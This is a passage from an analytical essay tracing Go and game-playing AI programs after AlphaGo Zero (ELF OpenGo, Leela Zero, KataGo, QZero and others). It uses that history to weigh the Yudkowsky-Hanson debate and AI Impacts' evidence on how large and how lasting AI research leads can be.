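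Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their program learned without human games on a 9 by 9 board and beat MoHex, a former champion program. Like AlphaGo Zero, it used one network with separate outputs for moves and evaluation, but it kept rollouts in its search, and its first expert was an ordinary Monte Carlo program without a network. The experiment was also far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's.

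*Nature* received DeepMind's paper on 7 April 2017 and published it on 18 October, while Anthony and colleagues posted theirs on 23 May. Neither group could therefore have read the other's published paper before writing its own. They could have exchanged ideas in conversation, since David Silver also taught at University College London, but there is no known evidence that they did. Their methods differ, so it is more likely that they worked independently.

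Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had also proposed letting DarkForest's network learn from its search, but they did not build such a system.

### AlphaZero

In December 2017, DeepMind posted a paper on AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero has no evaluator, so its self-play workers always use the newest network without waiting for it to be tested.

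AlphaZero matched the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days after only eight hours of training. It used 5,000 of Google's neural network processors (TPUs) for self-play and 64 more for training. DeepMind had not said how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's games, so these figures don't show how much of the speed-up came from hardware.

Facebook's researchers made a fairer comparison by training two small networks from scratch for 12 hours each, one by each method. The AlphaZero network won all 100 games between them. The researchers attributed this to AlphaZero's lack of waiting, which raised self-play output on their hardware more than fivefold.

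### Yuandong Tian's second Go program

Yuandong Tian and six colleagues built ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, and reused DarkForest's code for applying the rules of Go. They trained a prototype in April 2018, six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and four months after the AlphaZero paper.

The ELF OpenGo prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, playing five against each. They included Kim Ji-seok, then third, and Shin Jin-seo, then fifth. The program ran on one GPU with 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 search passes, and did not search during its opponents' turns. The professionals had no time limit and were paid extra for winning. Most games lasted three or four hours.

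A program with a true winning rate of 86% would win 20 games in a row only about one time in twenty, so its lead over these players was probably more than 300 Elo points. These wins are stronger evidence than Fine Art's online results from 2017, because slow games give people the best chance to exploit a program's mistakes. Tian and colleagues sometimes saw such mistakes, in ladders for example, when the program's estimate of its chances dropped suddenly, but the professionals could not hold on to the advantage.

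After the prototype, the team made a clean training run with 2,000 GPUs for self-play and eight for training. It produced about 20 million games, and the final network was about 150 points stronger than the prototype. The paper gives the length of this run as nine days in one place and about 16 in another. The longer figure fits better with the reported training speed of 10 to 15 minutes per 1,000 batches, at which the run's 1.5 million batches would take between 10 and 16 days. If the run took 16 days, self-play used 32,000 GPU-days, about 570 times as many as DarkForest's basic training run, and on faster GPUs.

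DeepMind's papers left out several settings, including the constant that balances exploration against results in the search. The Facebook team settled on 1.5. The papers also omitted the size of the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that steers search threads onto different paths, and Tian and colleagues tested seven values for it.

| Virtual loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
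| Games won against a setting of 1 | 22% | 37% | 49% | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |

A poor choice of this number could weaken a program by more than 200 Elo points, or about one amateur rank. But 1 was also the natural first guess, since it means assuming one loss per thread, so the omission probably didn't delay anyone for long.

Other problems appeared only when the system ran. Early in training, the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the training games became too similar. The team fixed this by training on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White. Training also suffered if self-play produced fewer than about ten games per training batch. A coding mistake once shrank the policy part of the training signal to 1/362 of its proper size, and the program stalled at amateur dan level.

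Ladders remained a weakness, as they had been for DarkForest's network. On a set of 100 ladder positions, the new network improved during training but still made mistakes at the end, and quadrupling the number of search passes did not remove them all. The researchers suspected that convolutional networks memorise particular ladders instead of learning the general rule, which human beginners pick up after a few examples.

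Too much changed between Tian's two projects to isolate one cause of their different results. In 2015 he worked mostly alone from published work on move prediction, and his program reached 5 dan. In 2018 he had a complete method to follow, a team, two more years of experience and several hundred times as much computing power. The method was also easier to follow because it no longer included the rollouts that Tian had failed to match in 2016.

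### Leela Zero and KataGo

Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017 to reproduce AlphaGo Zero with volunteers' computers. Leela Zero needed more than a year to reach the top level, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. In April 2018 it was the strongest open-source Go program, but ELF OpenGo's prototype beat it in 980 of 998 games, a lead of about 700 Elo points. Both teams worked from the same published method, so ELF OpenGo's larger network and greater computing power probably explain most of the gap, though its team also changed the training process.

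The largest reported saving in computation came from KataGo, a program by David Wu at the trading firm Jane Street. In June 2019, KataGo trained from scratch for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the same model Facebook had used. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reported that it reached ELF OpenGo's strength with about a fiftieth of the computation. The hardware figures are consistent with this, since KataGo used at most 532 GPU-days, and ELF OpenGo's self-play used 34 times as many if its run lasted nine days, or 60 times as many if it lasted 16.

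Wu explained the savings in a 2019 paper with the same title as Jane Street's first post. One improvement was to get more information from each game. AlphaGo Zero's value output learns from a single result per game, but KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Ownership adds 361 labels per finished game, which show where on the board the game was won. In 2016, Tian had blamed the lack of such detail for the difficulty of training value networks.

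KataGo also plays most self-play moves after a short search and runs a full search for only a minority, which it uses as training targets for the policy. This produces more finished games from the same computation. KataGo adds global pooling, which passes summaries of the whole board to every part of the network, so that a fight in one corner can affect how the network evaluates another.

KataGo also used DarkForest's main original idea, learning to predict the opponent's reply as well as its own next move. Wu credited Tian and Zhu with finding that this kind of prediction helped a network trained on human games. As far as he knew, KataGo was the first program to use it in AlphaZero-style training.

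According to KataGo's notes, a later run on about 29 GPUs reached superhuman strength in an estimated three to six days, and one person with a few strong GPUs could train a network from scratch to high amateur dan strength in a few days. DarkForest's network had needed training on human games to reach 3 dan.

### Eric Jang's rebuild

Jang, a former vice president of AI at the robotics company 1X Technologies, rebuilt an AlphaGo-style program during a sabbatical in 2026. Prime Intellect, a computing company, donated about $10,000 of computing power, and he used about $4,000 of it on early experiments and $3,000 on the final training run. He said that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand.

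His results don't yet support such a large claim. The version he put online had trained against KataGo's networks, so part of its strength came from an opponent that others had paid to train. He was still checking whether his system could learn from scratch at the time of the interview. The project's website, AutoGo, describes its network as trained from self-play, and the published code includes a training loop that uses only self-play. But in *AutoGo*, the notes to that code, Jang wrote in May 2026 that his best model "plays OK" and misjudges life and death.

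He blamed the training scoring rule, which counts any stones left on the board as alive. Most Go programs use this rule because a computer can apply it without judgement. Human players agree to remove dead stones before counting. A program trained this way can learn to ignore the difference unless its training games continue until one side has captured the dead stones.

Jang expected that the first team to solve a problem would need much more computation than later teams. DeepMind had no strong program to train against and cared more about getting a result than about saving computation. Later teams can start from an existing program and skip the slow early stage. Jang found that training first on a small 9 by 9 board also shortened that stage. He found that several of KataGo's refinements became unnecessary when his network began by training against KataGo. He called these impressions from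 his own experiments, not tested findings.

Jang's project also needed little labour because he used Anthropic's Claude models to write code, run experiments and tune settings. He said they did this well but were poor at choosing which experiment to run next or recognising that a line of work had failed. He often had to notice a problem with the system himself before the model could find the cause.

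### Training without search

The other programs in this line use tree search to produce better moves for the network to learn. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, removed the search from training. Their program, QZero, came from the Chinese games company NetEase in January 2026. It has a single network that gives every legal move a value, *Q*, for the player making it. It chooses moves at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with *Q*.

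To train the network, the program looks at the position after a move and estimates how good it is for the opponent:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bigl[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \ln \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bigr]$$

Here *s′* is the position after move *a*, and *π*(*a′*|*s′*) is the probability of each reply. The reward *r* is zero until the game ends. The constant *α*, set to 0.081, controls how much the program varies its moves, and the term with the logarithm adds a small bonus for variety. If the opponent has two replies worth 1.0 and 0.9, the program would play them with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. Their average value is 0.98, the bonus adds 0.04, and the new target for *a* is −1.02. Over many updates, the result at the end of the game comes to affect the values of earlier moves.

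This learning is fragile because each estimate depends on other estimates, which are all meaningless at first. In three attempts to start training this way, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. Liu and Wang then added an initial training stage in which the network learned directly from the results of finished games, and all three further attempts succeeded.

QZero trained for five months on seven consumer GPUs. Playing without search against people on an online server, it settled at 5 dan, which the QZero paper converts to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. The paper describes this strength as comparable to that of AlphaGo without search, which it rates at about 2,200. That figure is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's 2016 tests, which rated the policy network alone at 1,517. The nearest figure in those tests, 2,177, belongs to a version that used tree search but no rollouts.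 Either way, QZero is far weaker than the complete AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

QZero shows that a network can reach strong amateur level through self-play without expert games or search, and its strength was still rising when Liu and Wang tested it. It does not show that leaving out search saves computation. Its five months on seven GPUs come to about 1,050 GPU-days, roughly twice KataGo's total in June 2019, and KataGo became much stronger. The comparison is inexact because KataGo had faster GPUs and QZero's figure includes two months of adjusting settings. Liu and Wang left open which approach uses computation more efficiently.

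### Which ingredients other groups found, and which they copied

The table traces the main ingredients of these programs. The last column measures delays from publication, when other groups could first copy a method. "None known" means only that no published work described here reports an independent discovery. When two groups found the same thing independently, they finished within two months of each other.

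| Ingredient | Found first by | Found independently by | Copied by, and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network that predicts expert moves | Clark and Storkey, December 2014 | Maddison and colleagues, December 2014 | Facebook, 8 months; most leading programs, 15 months |
| That network combined with tree search | Maddison and colleagues, December 2014 | None known, though Clark and Storkey proposed it | Facebook, 11 months, with its own search design |
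| Training on moves beyond the next one | Tian and Zhu, November 2015 | None known | KataGo, 39 months, for the opponent's reply only |
| Large value network trained on self-play | DeepMind, by October 2015 | None known | Zen, 7 months |
| Learned rollouts that reuse moves from the tree | DeepMind, by October 2015 | None known | Tian copied the pattern model within 2 months but not its strength |
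| Training on the search's own choices, without human games | DeepMind, by April 2017 | Anthony, Tian and Barber, May 2017 | Leela Zero, under 3 months; Facebook, 6 months |
| One residual network for moves and evaluation | DeepMind, by April 2017 | Anthony, Tian and Barber for the shared network, 2017 | Leela Zero, under 3 months; Facebook, 6 months |

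## What the case says about the size and length of AI leads

One conclusion people draw from AlphaGo is that a single project can jump far ahead of a whole field. The argument has three steps:

1. In early 2016 AlphaGo was about four amateur ranks stronger than the best commercial programs, which had gained about one rank in the previous four years.
2. DeepMind achieved this with about 20 people and few new ideas, so the state of the field gave little warning.
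3. Work on general AI systems could go the same way, and one project could get far ahead before anyone responded.

DarkForest supports a calmer conclusion, that rivals were already close and needed only time and resources:

1. Two groups published the move-predicting network in December 2014, and a year later Facebook had one about as good as DeepMind's.
2. The rest of AlphaGo's advantage came from things any rich laboratory can get, such as computing power, experienced staff and months of testing.
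3. Rivals did get them, and stayed only about a year behind.

Most of these premises are compatible, because the argument for a leap is about strength and the argument for a close race is about ideas. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained how competitors can have similar ideas but differ greatly in strength. He argued that an earlier system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability. He wrote that AlphaGo "only contained a very small amount of innovation relative to previous AI technology" but still broke the trend in Go.

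DarkForest fits Yudkowsky's passage well, although the passage does not mention it. DarkForest had a comparable network, a tree search and more GPUs during play, but it was still about 1,000 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo. The case also weakens the claim that rivals needed "only" time and resources. Tian had DeepMind's paper but could not make its rollouts work as well, and no rival is known to have trained a large value network before DeepMind explained how.

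### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely. As Yudkowsky recalled, Hanson believed that AI progress depends less on a system's basic design than on accumulated knowledge of each field and on special components that many companies build and sell to each other.

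In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of his debate with Hanson. He argued that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. It was also simple, whereas Hanson held that adapting AI to any one field takes components from a whole market, so a single laboratory should not pull far ahead. Yudkowsky added that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level, without any system improving itself. He admitted that he would not have predicted this and would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

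He wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it was because Google had processors others could not get, because DeepMind had unusual expertise in using existing ideas such as residual networks, or both. He named no rival program. Neither obstacle lasted long. Six months after DeepMind's paper, Facebook's prototype, trained on ordinary GPUs, was beating top professionals. Facebook needed a great many GPUs, though, and the volunteers behind Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level.

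The evidence on design favours Yudkowsky more. In DeepMind's tests, the new network design accounted for about 1,200 Elo points, and other teams could use it without spending years collecting Go knowledge. But residual networks, which were part of that design, came from image recognition research, so DeepMind was drawing on a shared stock of components, much as Hanson would expect.

The speed of AlphaGo Zero's progress is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wrote that the program uses four of Google's processors and became superhuman after three days of self-play. But those four processors only ran the finished program in a game. DeepMind did not disclose how many machines produced the training games, and Facebook later used 2,000 GPUs for the same task. Much of the speed therefore depended on how many games DeepMind could run at once.

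Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple designs could matter a great deal for specific tasks. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting methods and linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. But most software solves problems by combining tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity is the main difficulty, and he expected the same of a system that could do most of the work in an economy. He therefore saw AlphaGo Zero as little evidence on whether simple tools would ever be enough for such a system. He made no claim in this reply about DeepMind's rivals in Go.

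Hanson had discussed rivals in general terms in an earlier post about the original AlphaGo, *How Different AGI Software* on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that a small team working in secret can sometimes make a large gain in one product, but a nation grows steadily because its economy adds up the work of many teams. He compared Go programs to products and general AI to a nation, because general AI would need nearly the whole range of skills that an economy uses. If general AI followed the usual pattern for software, many firms would build it with a lot of sharing, and "no one team or firm would be very far in advance of the others."

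Hanson can therefore accept that AlphaGo jumped ahead of every other Go program and still reject extending that conclusion to general AI. He said he would change his mind if a dataset of software projects showed some kinds of AI software making larger and more general jumps than software usually does. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance would also change his mind. AlphaGo is one such innovation, but on his account a narrow one.

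Most commenters on Hanson's reply thought he gave AlphaGo Zero too little weight. One argued that the program had replaced a complicated combination of tools with a single simpler one, which is the opposite of what Hanson's account of software predicts. This objection is fair for Go, but as another commenter pointed out, it would extend to general AI only if the same simplification happened repeatedly across much broader tasks.

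### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

How surprising AlphaGo's strength was depends on how fast programs had been improving before it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. In an example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the technology arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 10 years as substantial and one of at least 100 as large.

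The investigation contains 21 finished case studies, which cover chess and image recognition but not Go. AI Impacts still considered Go important, and singled out recent Go programs as a possible jump in Elo rating "adjusted for hardware" in a list of suggested projects that Sempere quotes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that the group had not investigated the related claim that AlphaZero was a jump.

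Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman strength in 2017. This measures the time the whole climb took, not how far AlphaGo was above the trend when it appeared.

The group's method can give a rough answer, using DeepMind's ratings and two estimates of past progress. The slower estimate is Zen's rise from 5 dan in 2011 to 6 dan in 2015, or about 58 Elo points a year. The faster one comes from Yamashita, who in 2011 extended the then-current trend and predicted superhuman programs within four years. To get from 5 dan to the level of the top professionals by then, programs would have had to gain about 450 points a year.

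| AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone | At 58 points a year | At 450 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 961 points, with eight GPUs | 17 years | 2 years |
| About 250 points, with one GPU | 4 years | Under 1 year |

Only one of the four figures reaches AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. All four are imprecise, because the conversion from ranks to Elo is approximate and the one-GPU version had less time per move than Crazy Stone. But better data would not remove the wide spread among them, which comes from choosing which years set the trend and whether to adjust for hardware.

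The size of a lead depends on the past trend used to measure it, in other technologies as well as Go. AI Impacts found that the steamship Great Eastern, completed in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time in tonnage if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth rate was itself rising. For Go, the slower estimate of progress covers the four years before AlphaGo, when progress had stalled, and the faster one includes the rapid gains that followed the invention of Monte Carlo tree search. Anyone who expected deep networks to bring similar gains would have been less surprised by AlphaGo.

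### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Miles Brundage, who researched how to forecast AI progress, argued that comparisons of AI programs should account for team size and computing power in an analysis that the Future of Life Institute published the day before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol. He thought observers should track several states of the art, such as the best program from a small team with little computing power and the best from a large team with a great deal. Comparing distributed AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes these categories. He could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, while AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920.

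Brundage wrote that deep learning was already improving other Go programs before DeepMind announced its result. His examples were DarkForest, which rose two to three ranks within months, and an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks. He wrote that counting these newer programs would reduce AlphaGo's lead slightly but not remove it.

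Brundage also disputed that AlphaGo came a decade early. Coulom had said a win over a professional was ten years away, but nobody had surveyed experts systematically. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. A forecast Yamashita made in 2011 was only about a year off.

Brundage thought the best test would be to play DarkForest against AlphaGo on equal hardware, but Facebook had taken DarkForest offline. He suspected that hardware explained much of the gap. The published figures are evidence against this, since DarkForest used far more GPU time per move than single-machine AlphaGo, although less CPU power. Adjusting for GPUs shrinks AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, which used none, and enlarges its lead over DarkForest, which used many. Part of DeepMind's achievement was building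 a program that played better when given more hardware.

More hardware made AlphaGo stronger at a steady but slow rate. Constantin (2017) observed in *Performance Trends in AI* that AlphaGo's rating rose only roughly linearly as its hardware grew exponentially, so faster gains would need better algorithms. Between 8 and 280 GPUs, each doubling added about 54 points. At that rate, a rival running the same program on a tenth of the hardware would be about 180 points behind, which is less than one amateur rank. But the value network added 474 points, so a rival without one would need more than 400 times the hardware to make up the difference.

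Brundage also used these numbers to explain why leaps can happen. He extended the hardware curve to about five minutes of thinking per move, with no change to the algorithm, and arrived at roughly Lee Sedol's level. Human players, from amateur to professional, occupy a fairly narrow band on this curve. He suggested that if nobody had seriously tried until 10 or 20 years later, the first team to do so might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one step. On this view, the size of a jump depends partly on how much cheap hardware has built up before someone uses it.

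It is also possible that DeepMind's program improved without a jump. Issawiki's page raises the questions of how many designs DeepMind tried before AlphaGo and how good the second-best one was. DeepMind's program was probably near 2 dan at the end of 2014 and beat a professional ten months later. The team kept an internal leaderboard of its experiments, which could show whether the program gained strength in many small steps or a few large ones. If the steps were small, outsiders saw a leap because DeepMind published only at the beginning and the end.

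### A year's lead can be large or small

A lead's length is how far rivals trail in time, and its size is how far they trail in strength. The size is roughly the length multiplied by the leader's rate of progress, so leads of the same length can differ greatly in size.

At the pace of the commercial programs before AlphaGo, a program one year ahead of a rival would have led by about 58 Elo points and won 58% of their games. By DeepMind's own ratings, AlphaGo gained about 1,700 points in the 15 months from the Fan Hui match to Master, or nearly 1,400 a year. At that pace, a rival one year behind would win about one game in 2,700. Ratings based on games between versions of the same program exaggerate gains, but even at half that rate the rival would win about one game in 50.

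A year's delay can therefore be evidence of a small lead or a large one, because the rivals were close behind in time but had almost no chance of winning games against AlphaGo. Yudkowsky is concerned with periods of fast progress, when a lead of a few months could be large enough to matter. The evidence from Go supports him to the extent that DeepMind's progress sped up and its rivals' delay did not obviously shorten to make up for it.

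A lead can also last for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Sempere notes that nobody built a ship longer than the Great Eastern for 41 years, and he attributes the jump in length partly to one engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who was willing to disregard economic incentives. In Go, by contrast, Tencent and the Zen team wanted to catch up and could start from a published method.

### What rivals found for themselves

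In two cases, different groups independently found the same ingredient, and both times the parts were public and a small experiment could show that the idea worked. Two groups published deep networks for predicting moves in December 2014, when GPUs, image-recognition networks and millions of recorded positions were available. In 2017, after AlphaGo had shown that a network and a search work well together, two groups published methods for training a network on its own search's choices. The Edinburgh move-prediction network took four days to train on one graphics card, and Anthony and colleagues tested their training method on a small Hex board.

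Other teams adopted the value network only by copying DeepMind. DeepMind's own first attempt failed, and fixing it took 30 million self-play games, so a small experiment would have suggested that the idea did not work. Tian's difficulty with the rollouts may have come from details that DeepMind's paper left out. Both cases suggest that a leader keeps its advantage longest where rivals must spend heavily before they can see that an approach works, or must learn skills that papers don't describe.

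However, researchers don't always rediscover ideas that take few resources to try. Training a network to predict several future moves was one such idea, and only Facebook is known to have tried it before KataGo. Few people were working on Go, and they had many other things to try.

The known cases also don't show how long DeepMind's lead would have lasted if it had published nothing. *Nature* published AlphaGo's value network less than four months after the Fan Hui match, and from then on nobody had a reason to invent it again. Rivals might otherwise have found it in another six months, or not for years. The best evidence is Tencent's Fine Art, which took about 11 months to match the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. DeepMind kept its improvements secret during that time, but Tencent could build on the method already published.

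### From Go to general AI systems

Every finished game of Go has an exact score and a winner, so a program can create its own training labels without limit, which is how AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games. Many tasks that people want general AI systems to do have no such score. This could slow a leader down, but it could also slow its rivals, who would find it harder to tell what they were missing. Yudkowsky expected this objection, writing that Hanson's side might now say the wider world contains facts that are slow to learn even for a very fast AI. He thought they should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it, since a mistake could be disastrous.

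Public data also helped keep the Go projects close together. Facebook, DeepMind and the Edinburgh group could all train on games from KGS. A project with private data could keep a lead even after rivals learned its method. Tencent's own Go server gave it this sort of advantage.

AlphaGo's lead would probably have been smaller in a more crowded field. Its rivals in 2015 were the work of individuals and small teams, so the lead partly reflects how little others had tried. AI Impacts raised the same question about AlphaZero, asking whether anyone had previously put much effort into building one system that could play several games. When many well-funded laboratories work on the same problem, someone is more likely to have already found each easy improvement, so a leap of this size is less likely. But even a crowded field could contain an approach that looks like a failure until someone spends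 enough on it.

Go is also only one case, and people discuss it because it was striking. AI Impacts looked mainly for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and still found a large, clear jump in only 12 of 38. The two closest comparisons had no such jump. AlexNet, the network that brought deep learning to image recognition in 2012, was not ten years ahead of the trend in recognition errors, although that trend covered only two years. In chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found a four-year jump in 2008 but no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts wrote that if AlphaZero was a real jump but the only one among many recent advances, it is not clear that it should raise expectations of further jumps very much. The group would think further jumps more likely if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working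 to improve.

A more recent estimate suggests shorter delays. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. This gap is different from DeepMind's lead of about a year in Go, because it does not show how far the leading laboratory is ahead of its nearest rival, which may also keep its models closed.

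The two figures also have different starting points. Outsiders can compare only models they have access to, so the figure for today's models starts when they get access. The year in Go starts on the day AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, when hardly anyone knew about the match. Zen played Cho Chikun on nearly even terms about ten months after DeepMind published its AlphaGo paper. Developers today can also test a rival's released model and may learn from its answers. Zen's and Fine Art's developers had only AlphaGo's published games and papers, and their programs never played it in public.
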